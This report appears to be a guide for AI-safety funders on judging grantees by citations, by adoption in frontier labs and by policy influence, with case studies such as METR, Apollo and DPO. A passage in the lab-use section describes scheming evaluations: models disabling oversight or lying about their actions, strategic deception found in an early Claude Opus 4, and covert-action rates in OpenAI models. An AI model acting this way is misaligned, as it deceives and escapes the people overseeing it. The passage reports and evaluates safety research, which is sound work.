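The most detailed comparison of institutions, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It identifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It uses citation counts from Google Scholar and divides each paper and its citations among institutions by their share of the paper's authors.

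Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities. Most of the companies' lead came from papers on alignment and model testing. Universities drew more citations for work on ethics and bias. The companies' lead mostly disappeared when papers were counted instead of citations, though Google DeepMind still published more safety papers than any single university.

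The study gives its full institutional breakdown for generative AI research as a whole, not for safety alone. These are some of the results:

| Institution | Papers (fractional) | Citations (fractional) | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
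| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The average company paper had about three and a half times as many citations as the average university paper. But Microsoft, at 32, was barely ahead of the University of Washington, at 30, so working at a company alone doesn't explain the gap. The averages for the smaller companies also depend heavily on single papers. Including the OpenAI paper missing from the data would have raised OpenAI's average from 278 to about 470. The study didn't adjust citation counts for the papers' age, so some of the differences could come from when each institution published.

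ETO's *AI safety*, which covers articles from 2019 to 2024 and gives every institution full credit for a joint paper, has a less one-sided result. Among leading universities, Carnegie Mellon averaged 90.3 citations per safety article, Berkeley 84.4 and MIT 73.5. All three averaged more than Meta (70.5), Amazon (59) and IBM (45), but less than Microsoft (99.7). An unnamed row that is almost certainly Google's has a far higher average of 199.5.

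Neither source shows whether academic or independent groups have more influence on other researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* didn't track independent nonprofits. ETO's lists of leading organizations rank them by number of articles, and the tenth-ranked organization has 326 articles, far more than most alignment nonprofits could produce. A funder comparing Redwood with CHAI would have to count their citations itself.

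### Whose work collects citations

Large companies have advantages that have little to do with the quality of an individual paper. They can run experiments that few others can afford, on models that many people already use. Choice of topic explains only part of their lead in citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* controlled for topic and estimated that a university paper had at most a 1% to 2% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, while a company paper's chance was as high as about 9%. The analysis couldn't separate the effect of better research from that of greater resources or fame.

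Reputation and personal connections also affect what researchers cite. Thelwall and colleagues list a tendency to cite well-known scholars, friends and editors among the usual objections to citation counts. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,746 papers from language processing conferences and found that researchers often cited people close to them in the co-author network, especially when citing work to support their own. This helps any group with many collaborators. An independent group with a lab co-author gets some of the lab's visibility, while a researcher working alone on an LTFF grant has neither a famous employer nor many former co-authors.

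Papers on popular topics have more potential citations. Far more conference papers are about interpretability than about control, so a competent interpretability paper could be cited by many more papers than an excellent control paper. Benchmarks and datasets do especially well because everyone who uses one has a reason to cite it. Liu and colleagues found that papers cited only as background averaged 670 citations, compared with 322 for papers cited for contrast or criticism. They also found that authors often cited large benchmark papers only as background.

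Citation counts put theory at a disadvantage because few people work on a given theoretical question and a proof may take years to find a use. Hicks and Wouters report that top mathematics journals average about three citations per recent article, compared with about 30 in cell biology. An alignment theorist whose papers appear under "machine learning" in a database will look unproductive next to people running experiments. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* notes that universities often develop basic concepts that companies then apply and refine. Later papers may cite only the application, so much of the credit for useful theory may go elsewhere.

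Citation counts also depend on the format of the work. Even if a database includes a forum post, a researcher who learned from it may link to it in another post but never cite it in a paper. When MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programs in 2024, the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. Confidential tests get no citations, even if they uncover a serious flaw in a model before release.

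Overall, citation counts favor academic groups over independent ones whose main output is posts, private testing or advice. This bias is much smaller for independent groups that publish experiments at conferences. Among university groups, citation counts can undervalue theorists the most.

### Citations and expert judgments of quality

The largest study of whether citations match experts' opinions used scores from the UK's Research Excellence Framework, in which more than 1,000 experts assess work submitted by universities. Their assessments help determine about £2 billion of funding a year. At least two experts scored each article from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigor. Thelwall and colleagues had temporary access to the provisional scores and compared them with normalized citations for 87,739 journal articles in 34 fields.

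Articles with more citations tended to have higher quality scores in every field, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Correlations were highest in medicine, biology, chemistry and physics, and lowest in the arts and humanities. In chemistry the correlation was 0.57 and in mathematics 0.35. Even a correlation of 0.5 means citations account for only about a quarter of the variation in quality rankings.

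A very high citation count did not guarantee quality. In every field, at least one of the 25 most-cited articles received fewer than four stars, and in most fields the 25 averaged below 3.5. Quality rose roughly in line with the logarithm of citations, so going from 10 citations to 20 indicated about as much additional quality as going from 100 to 200.

Citations are more reliable for large sets of papers, since accidents that affect single papers tend to cancel out. Earlier comparisons of whole UK departments, cited by Thelwall and colleagues, found correlations as high as 0.9 in psychology. An alignment group with ten papers is too small to benefit much. A bias that affects all of a group's papers in the same direction won't cancel out however many it writes, so a theory group with 100 papers will still look worse than it is.

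The UK results don't fully apply to alignment research because the study included only journal articles that academics had chosen as their best work, leaving out conference papers and forum posts. Evidence from machine learning conferences is more relevant, though the samples are smaller. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found only a weak relationship between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and the papers' citations per month. At conferences that cover many topics, a popular topic could raise a paper's citation count regardless of its quality.

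*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a much stronger correlation of 0.57, but among only 126 papers. It also cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. The difference is probably because a sample with both accepted and rejected papers covers a wider range of quality, and because acceptance itself brings a paper more readers. Most funders will compare groups that already publish at good conferences, so they should expect the weaker correlation.

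None of these studies asked experts whether a paper made AI safer. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), academic definitions of research quality usually combine rigor, originality and significance. A paper could have all three and still solve a problem that doesn't matter for catastrophic risk.

### AI-written papers

Researchers now use language models to find references and draft parts of their papers, which changes what a citation means. Liu and colleagues took conference papers from 2025, removed the sentences containing citations, and had six language models fill each gap with the same number of real papers. The models' choices tended to be older than the human authors' choices and had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. Humans cited 19% of works to contrast with or criticize them, compared with 11% to 17% for the models.

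If authors accept such suggestions, famous papers will widen their lead in citations, and readers will be less likely to notice a recent paper from a small nonprofit. The models did help outsiders in one way, by citing more people from beyond the author's own circle. Both effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

Language models also invent references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and measured how much the share of untraceable titles had risen since before language models were common. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The real people named in these references had on average 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references.

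Invented references probably have little direct effect on a comparison between grantees. They were about 0.4% of references on the preprint server arXiv by August 2025, and a citation to a nonexistent paper normally doesn't add to a real paper's count. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid citations in 1.07% of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. The rate rose to 1.61% in 2025 from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. The larger problem is that even the genuine references in papers with invented ones leaned toward prominent authors, according to Zhao and colleagues.

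Deliberate manipulation can have a much bigger effect on one person's record. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes fake preprints by nonexistent authors that appeared to be real papers reworded by a language model. The references in these preprints benefited one researcher in particular, who denies any involvement. One of that researcher's conference papers had 91 citations when investigators checked, and all but four came from preprint servers. Google Scholar counts citations from preprints, and it also covers independent groups better than any other database. An evaluator who uses it should open a sample of the papers that cite each group's most successful work.

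### Using citations in a grant review

Citations are still useful in a review because they are public, easy to collect, and reflect the choices of many people with no stake in the grant. If neither a lab nor a government has used a paper, most of its influence probably comes through other researchers, and citations are a reasonable sign of whether those researchers noticed it. Citations are most informative when the grant was meant to interest mainstream machine learning researchers in safety. In that case, the evaluator should look at who cites the work. A paper with 60 citations, 45 of them from outside AI safety, may have served the grant's purpose better than a paper with 100 from a few friendly groups.

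The objection to counting citations is that a paper can be noticed without being valuable for safety. In the human-written papers that Liu and colleagues studied, about 60% of citations merely mentioned the earlier work, and 21% supported it. Some work also attracts citations because it is commercially useful. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions is part of the applied alignment research that, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, helped make AI companies' products prominent. The paper's 13,000 citations can't show how much of that research made AI safer and how much made AI products easier to sell.

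Hicks and Wouters recommend using numbers to support expert judgment, not replace it, and choosing measures that fit a program's stated goals. For a grant to test models confidentially, that would mean leaving citations out of the evaluation. They also advise letting researchers check the data about themselves.

They also warn that measures change behavior. In the 1990s Australia funded universities partly by the number of papers they published, and by 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth about A$800. Universities published more papers, but the additional ones appeared in less-cited journals. If a safety funder renewed grants based on citations, its grantees would have a reason to write another benchmark instead of working on a neglected problem.

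Hicks and Wouters also caution against false precision and consider one decimal place enough for a journal's average citation count. Even one decimal can be too much for a small group. If a group has ten papers and one paper's normalized score rises from 1.0 to 4.0, the group's average rises by 0.3. A gap of that size between a university group and a nonprofit is no reason to fund one over the other.

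## Checking whether frontier labs use the work

Citations show whether other researchers noticed a group's work, but a funder also wants to know whether frontier labs use it, because those labs decide how the most capable models behave. Grantees have an incentive to say that labs use their work, and "used by Anthropic" could mean that Anthropic cited the work or that it canceled a release because of it.

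### Five grades of evidence

The grades below run from weak evidence to strong. A system card is the report a lab issues with a new model, describing the model's abilities, testing and safeguards.

| Grade | Evidence | Where to look | What to ask the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | A lab paper cites the work | Reference lists in the lab's papers and system cards | Did the work affect the research, or is it only background? |
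| Used | Lab staff use the tool, dataset or method | Methods sections, acknowledgments and public code | Which team uses it, since when, and for what? |
| Reported | The lab gives results from the test in a system card | System cards and risk reports | Which version of the model took the test, and who ran it? |
| Commissioned | The lab engages the group to do work for it, paid or unpaid | Sections on outside testing, and the group's own disclosures | Who proposed the work, and who controlled what the group could publish? |
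| Acted on | The lab changes training, safeguards or a release because of the work | Successive system cards, revised policies and release announcements | Who decided, when, and what would they have done without it? |

The evaluator gives each output the highest grade that the lab's own documents support, and lists separately any use that only the group or its funder claims. Funding from a lab doesn't count as use. For example, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies supported, paid the University of Illinois to study the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, but the grant isn't evidence that a lab has used the results.

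The grades measure how strong the evidence of influence is, not how much good the work did. A software package that 50 lab researchers open every week may prevent more harm than a commissioned test that nobody acts on, so an evaluator shouldn't convert the grades to points and average them.

Labs leave a lot out of their documents, so the evaluator also has to ask their staff. The best person to ask is someone who would have used the work but is not the group's usual contact. An example of use with a date is much better evidence than "We found it valuable", because a lab employee loses nothing by praising a partner. If the work is confidential, the lab may still be willing to confirm in a sentence that it took place and say whether it changed a decision. The evaluator should ask the lab the same questions about both groups, since a group with better contacts will otherwise collect more confirmations.

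### Independent groups that labs have used

Manifund, a funding platform, names several former grantees in an appeal for donations and says labs have used their work. Manifund benefits if donors believe this, so the labs' own documents are better evidence.

Manifund credits Apollo with the first empirical tests for scheming, which is when a model pursues its own goals while hiding this from the people in charge of it. In a typical test, researchers give a model a task, let it find information showing that its goal conflicts with its developers' wishes, and record whether it disables oversight or lies about what it did. Manifund also says that Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

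Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, confirms this in Anthropic's case. Apollo tested an early version of the model and found so much strategic deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version, but the documents support "commissioned" and not "acted on", because Anthropic would probably have corrected the problem without Apollo. Anthropic wrote that its own staff had seen similar behavior in similar early versions, and it attributed most of the problem to the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it had not yet corrected.

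Apollo's work with OpenAI comes closer to the top grade. In a September 2025 study, the two organizations trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert behavior before acting. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though part of the drop may have come from models recognizing that they were in a test. OpenAI changed its training only for experimental versions, so an evaluator would need to ask whether it used the method on a model it released.

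Use by a lab also doesn't guarantee that the research is sound. Transformer quotes a paper whose authors fear that studies of scheming could repeat the mistakes of research on ape language 50 years ago. They point out that most of the studies come from a small, overlapping set of researchers who already expected dangerous AI. If lab staff share those expectations, their interest in the tests doesn't independently confirm the findings.

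SAE Lens, the package by Joseph Bloom mentioned earlier, helps researchers train and study sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. Neuronpedia is a website for exploring those parts. According to Manifund, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia, and Bloom worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for DeepMind's Gemma models. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for tracing a model's internal steps and directed readers to Neuronpedia to explore the results. This is enough evidence to grade Neuronpedia as "used". The evidence for SAE Lens is weaker, because Bloom's work with DeepMind doesn't show that DeepMind's researchers use the package.

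Eleos AI studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Manifund describes Eleos's evaluation of Claude Opus 4 as the first welfare evaluation that a lab officially commissioned for a frontier model. Eleos interviewed the model about its experiences and preferences, and found that its statements about consciousness depended heavily on how the interviewer framed the question. Anthropic included Eleos's findings in the system card, so the work earns the grade "commissioned". In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and cited its own tests of the model's preferences as part of the reason. An evaluator therefore can't credit that change to Eleos without asking.

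### University work that labs have used

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, trains a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The older approach uses those preferences to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the first model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. DPO leaves out the second model and adjusts the first one directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the model's starting point.

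In its April 2025 announcement of the Llama 4 models, Meta listed DPO as the last stage of training. DPO earns the grade "acted on" because a large AI company used an academic method to train models it released. The Stanford researchers didn't need a commission or access to an unreleased model, because Meta could implement the method from their paper. But DPO trains a model toward whatever preferences are in the data, so if people tend to choose flattering answers, it will produce a more flattering model.

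A more recent academic example is CyberGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in real open-source software. The researchers released it in June 2025, and Anthropic published CyberGym results in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. CyberGym therefore earns the grade "reported" within four months of release. Anthropic ran the test itself, so the Berkeley group may not know how else the company has used it.

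The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is harder to credit to one kind of institution. Its roughly 3,600 questions measure hazardous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Manifund describes it as a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate, supported by a grant that Dan Hendrycks recommended. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an independent nonprofit. People from that center, several universities and the company Scale AI were among those who wrote the paper.

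WMDP earns "reported" because xAI gave scores for it in the August 2025 model card for Grok 4. Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark of hazardous knowledge for research on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model), but that describes its use by researchers in general, not by labs. An evaluator comparing a university with a nonprofit should list WMDP as joint work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

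Showing that a lab acted on someone's work is hardest when the lab was already moving in the same direction. For example, in November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and five days later Anthropic said it had met a threshold for that kind of acceleration.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The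 doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, forecasts and about 15 interviews. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes its main findings. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes values below and above 2, the benchmark results alone aren't enough to establish whether the pace had doubled. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised it. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

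These were the main events of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | METR criticizes the case Anthropic made in February about the risks of automated research |
| June 4 | News coverage of Anthropic's own data on AI speeding up its research |
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
| August 12 | METR begins its assessment at Anthropic |
| October 26 | Anthropic files to sell shares, and warns investors that it may recognize an acceleration only after it has happened |
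| October 29 | METR finishes its work at Anthropic |
| November 2 | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment |
| November 9 | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not itself meet the threshold |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, judging from the assessment and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic then announced that it had met the threshold. The order of these events is not enough to credit METR with the announcement.

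But METR's publication can't have started the process. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the warning from November 2, three days before METR published. Anthropic had also been studying the question for months. In June, before METR's assessment began, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) described company data on faster coding, debugging and research.

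METR could still have influenced Anthropic before publishing anything. Its researchers met frequently with Anthropic's specialists on the subject and had to submit their full report of about 100 pages to the company for redaction. The warning on November 2 might therefore reflect METR's findings, but Anthropic might equally have reached the same conclusion on its own, using the data it had given METR. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on November 5 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

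An example with invented numbers shows how much the November 2 warning weakens the case for METR's influence. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that METR influenced Anthropic's decision. If an announcement by November 10 had a 60% chance with METR's influence and a 5% chance without it, the announcement would raise the probability of influence from 50% to 92%. But a company that has just said it may imminently meet a threshold is fairly likely to announce soon afterward that it has, even without METR's influence. If that chance was 40%, the probability of influence would rise only to 60%.

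Anthropic's stated reason doesn't settle the matter either. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) bases the decision on the company's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. This explains how Anthropic could say on November 9 that Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold and on November 10 that the company did. METR's work may be relevant to that reasoning even though its best-known figure describes past progress, because METR had also examined forecasts for a future model, and its estimate of acceleration bears directly on the "overall rate of progress".

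Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The forecasts were among the material METR couldn't describe in detail, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason for withholding them. METR acknowledged, in a passage translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

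The documents therefore support the grade "commissioned". Anthropic invited METR to do the work, although METR takes no payment from labs and receives only access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. To justify "acted on", an evaluator would need to know when Anthropic began reviewing the threshold and whether its internal case for the decision relied on METR's analysis. McCandlish promised a report on Anthropic's own analysis in the weeks after November 5, which an evaluator could check for credit to METR.

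METR's earlier reviews may have had effects that are easier to trace. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's August report estimated the acceleration. When METR reviewed that report, it calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public description, "less than a factor of 2", was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed it by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against that view.

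An evaluator can test for this kind of influence by comparing successive versions of a report with the reviewer's comments. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. If a passage METR criticized changed in the way METR recommended, that would be better evidence of influence than the order of two announcements.

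### Which groups this measure favors

In these cases, labs mostly invited the independent groups in, while the university groups produced methods and tests that anyone could use. Whether a lab invites a group depends on more than the quality of the group's research.

Personal ties help a group get its work used by a lab. Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR started. Transformer found that most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners at a frontier lab or in their own office. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A lab employee who needs a test before a release has the same reason to call a friend. The friend may well be the best person for the job, but the evaluator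 should ask how the lab found the group. Use by a lab with no previous connection to the group is better evidence of quality, though it is probably rarer, given how insular the labs looked in the co-authorship study described earlier.

Access to models matters even more, because nobody can test an unreleased model without it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR is the only group in the top tier of a three-tier system. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results, so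 two equally good evaluators in different tiers would have very different public records.

Labs also favor groups that can work to short deadlines. METR's assessment took about 11 weeks, and a test before a release has to fit the lab's schedule. A nonprofit can move several people onto such a project at once, which is harder for a professor who has classes to teach and doctoral students with theses to finish. Some independent groups also plan their research around the labs' needs. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work would feed directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. Academics can avoid the labs' deadlines by publishing a benchmark such as CyberGym, which a lab can run whenever it likes.

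Work that criticizes a lab is at a disadvantage in this check. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects researchers were willing to start. The account concerns OpenAI's own research, but a company that worries about unflattering papers has little reason to credit an outsider for one. It may fix the flaw without mentioning who found it. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since it gave METR far more access after METR criticized Anthropic's February report. For critical work, the evaluator should check whether the lab fixed the problem soon after publication, even if it never cited the critics.

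Research meant for future AI systems will also score badly. A proof about how to oversee systems far more capable than today's may be important, but no lab can apply it yet. The evaluator should mark such work "too early to tell" instead of treating the lack of use as a failure. Labs' interests also change for reasons unrelated to any one group's work. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability research. Hendrycks, a critic of interpretability, attributes the field's popularity largely to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. A good interpretability tool could lose its users at a lab when the lab's interests change, so the evaluator should record when the lab used it.

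### Work that is useful to labs but not to safety

One objection to this measure is that labs adopt what helps their business, whether or not it improves safety. DPO, for example, simplifies training and helps produce answers that customers like. Labs can also use outside tests for publicity. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then cite their safety research as a reason to trust them to build it. A lab could use a sound test from an independent group in this way without acting on the results.

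Safety work has to be used to protect anyone. Redwood's control methods, for example, prevent damage only if someone runs agents under them. A company's motive also matters less than what it does. If a lab trains a model to be less deceptive because deception hurts sales, users still benefit.

The reply is strongest for work that only a developer can apply, such as training methods and monitoring. A paper that helps a government write a better rule, or saves other researchers from a mistake, can be valuable even if no lab uses it. Even for work that only a developer can apply, the reply shows only that the work needs to be used, so the funder still has to ask what harm that use could prevent.

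Business reasons are less likely to explain a lab's decision when it goes against the lab's interests, such as delaying a release or publishing an embarrassing result. Anthropic let METR publish a finding that its August report had understated the acceleration while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding could have hurt the company, although evidence of rapid progress might also have attracted investors.

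An evaluator can record, beside the grade for each use, the harm that the use might prevent. DPO would get the highest grade, but the harm listed would be vague, such as models that ignore what people want. Apollo's tests for Anthropic would get a lower grade, with a specific harm listed, the release of a model that deceives its operators. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe would still rank DPO first if it looked only at the grades.

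## Tracing influence on laws, standards and government decisions

Governments decide what frontier labs must do, so a funder may also want to know whether a group's research changed a law, a technical standard or an official decision. There is usually less evidence of this influence than of influence on labs, because system cards often name the outside groups that tested a model, while statutes don't include reference lists. An evaluator can start with an hour-long database search and, if the funding decision justifies the time, work up to interviews that take weeks.

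### Searching policy documents for citations

Overton is a searchable index of policy documents, including government reports, parliamentary transcripts and think tank publications. By its own count, it holds more than 22 million documents from over 2,700 sources. Its software splits each document into paragraphs, scores each paragraph for signs of a reference (such as a journal's name or "et al."), and looks up the likely references in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* gives targets of at least 98% accuracy and at least 80% recall, so the software may miss up to a fifth of references. Recall is usually at least 95% for journal articles cited in English-language documents.

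Alignment research is harder to trace with Overton, which can't match a paper that is missing from Crossref unless Overton has indexed it separately as a policy document. arXiv registers its papers with DataCite instead of Crossref, so Overton probably misses most citations to work that exists only as an arXiv preprint. It is more likely to find citations to a think tank's report, because it also records citations from one policy document to another. Overton generally doesn't cover legislation, except for EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law.

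Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined the 17.5 million documents in Overton in June 2025 and found references to scholarly work in only 7.7% of them. The share was 4.7% for government documents and 31.0% for those from think tanks, which in Overton include charities. Governments published 85.7% of the documents and think tanks 6.0%. By these figures, only about half of the documents that cite research came from governments, and about a quarter came from think tanks. A "policy citation" may therefore be one nonprofit citing another. The evaluator should filter the results by type of source, then open each government document to see how it used the research.

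A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a group has failed to influence policy. Murat and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, based on a different database, in which policy documents had cited about 1.12% of 12.3 million papers. They also found that documents on law and politics were among the least likely to cite research. Searching for the group's name as well as its papers helps a little. The United Nations University found that such a search could pick up institutes that identifier-based searches missed, though it treats a mention as weaker evidence than a citation.

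### Comparing texts, checking records and asking officials

If a group proposed specific wording, the evaluator can look for that wording in the final law or standard. Rare phrases and unusual combinations of requirements are the most useful, since a common term like "risk assessment" could have come from many sources. The evaluator also has to check which text came first. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for AI developers, draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. An evaluator who ignored the dates might wrongly conclude that the EU had copied METR.

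Consultations and hearings leave a more direct record. For example, METR's *Comments on NIST's draft document* responded to guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Submitting comments proves only that the group tried to influence the guidance. As with a lab's risk reports, a revision that matched METR's comments would be much better evidence of influence, especially if few others had asked for the same change. Legislatures also publish lists of a bill's supporters and opponents, and often transcripts of testimony.

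Interviews take the most work, but they can reveal advice that left no public record. The best person to interview is whoever drafted the passage, who may be a junior official. The interviewer should first ask where the idea came from, without naming the grantee, and then ask about the grantee's work. Officials forget, and they may prefer to credit a famous professor over a lobbyist, so it is worth also interviewing someone who opposed the measure.

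### Testing rival explanations

Process tracing is a method, common in political science, for testing whether one event caused another in a single case. The evaluator lists each step by which the research may have affected the decision, along with other possible explanations for the decision. They then look for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

A "hoop test" is a check that a true explanation should almost always pass, so failing it weakens the explanation. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would hardly ever turn up unless the explanation were true, but its absence proves little. The table uses invented numbers and starts from even odds that a group's research influenced a law.

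| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the research had influence | Chance if it didn't | Probability of influence if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drafters had seen the research before finishing the text (hoop test) | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| An early draft credits the group for a clause (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Many claims of policy influence rest on evidence that a group published an idea, officials knew about it, and a law containing a similar idea followed. Such claims pass a hoop test, which is necessary but not sufficient to establish influence, because the officials could have got the idea from someone else.

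### From METR's proposal to California law

A responsible scaling policy commits an AI developer to test its models for dangerous abilities and to stop scaling up if its safeguards can't keep pace. METR set out the idea on September 26, 2023, while it was still a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the team wrote that it had designed the policies for labs, not policymakers, but hoped that voluntary use would provide a testbed for later regulation. Two years later, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both contained similar provisions for developers. METR's role in developing the idea is well documented, but its influence on SB 53 and the Code of Practice is much less so.

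The link to Anthropic is strong. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, also from September 2023, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". This is close to conclusive evidence of influence, because a company has little reason to credit an outsider who had no effect. But Anthropic also named policy proposals from the UK, the EU and the US as influences. According to Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said at the UK's AI safety summit that he had written several drafts from scratch and devised the policy's system of safety levels.

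Other companies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve with published policies, of which nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight describe conditions for halting development. Governments may deserve some of the credit, because sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish such policies. The UK government had also issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling", and *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), assessed Anthropic's policy against it.

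The best evidence of influence on legislation is *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office about California bill SB 294. The release states that the bill would require labs to "practice responsible scaling" and lists ARC as an organization consulted on it. Labs would have to explain which risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider new capabilities too dangerous to add. These requirements closely match three parts of METR's proposal, which METR called evaluation, response and limits. The announcement came about two weeks before METR's public post, so an evaluator who relied on publication dates would have ruled out METR's influence.

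SB 294 was only a statement of intent. Wiener followed it in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Wiener pursued the same kind of requirement for two years, so some of ARC's advice may well have made it into the final law.

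There are at least three other explanations for what SB 53 contains:

- **The governor's experts.** Wiener's office, in *What They Are Saying*, described the bill as enacting the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025, and Wiener added the transparency requirements to SB 53 a few weeks later. However, Wiener had wanted such requirements since 2023, so the experts may have made an old idea politically acceptable instead of supplying a new one.
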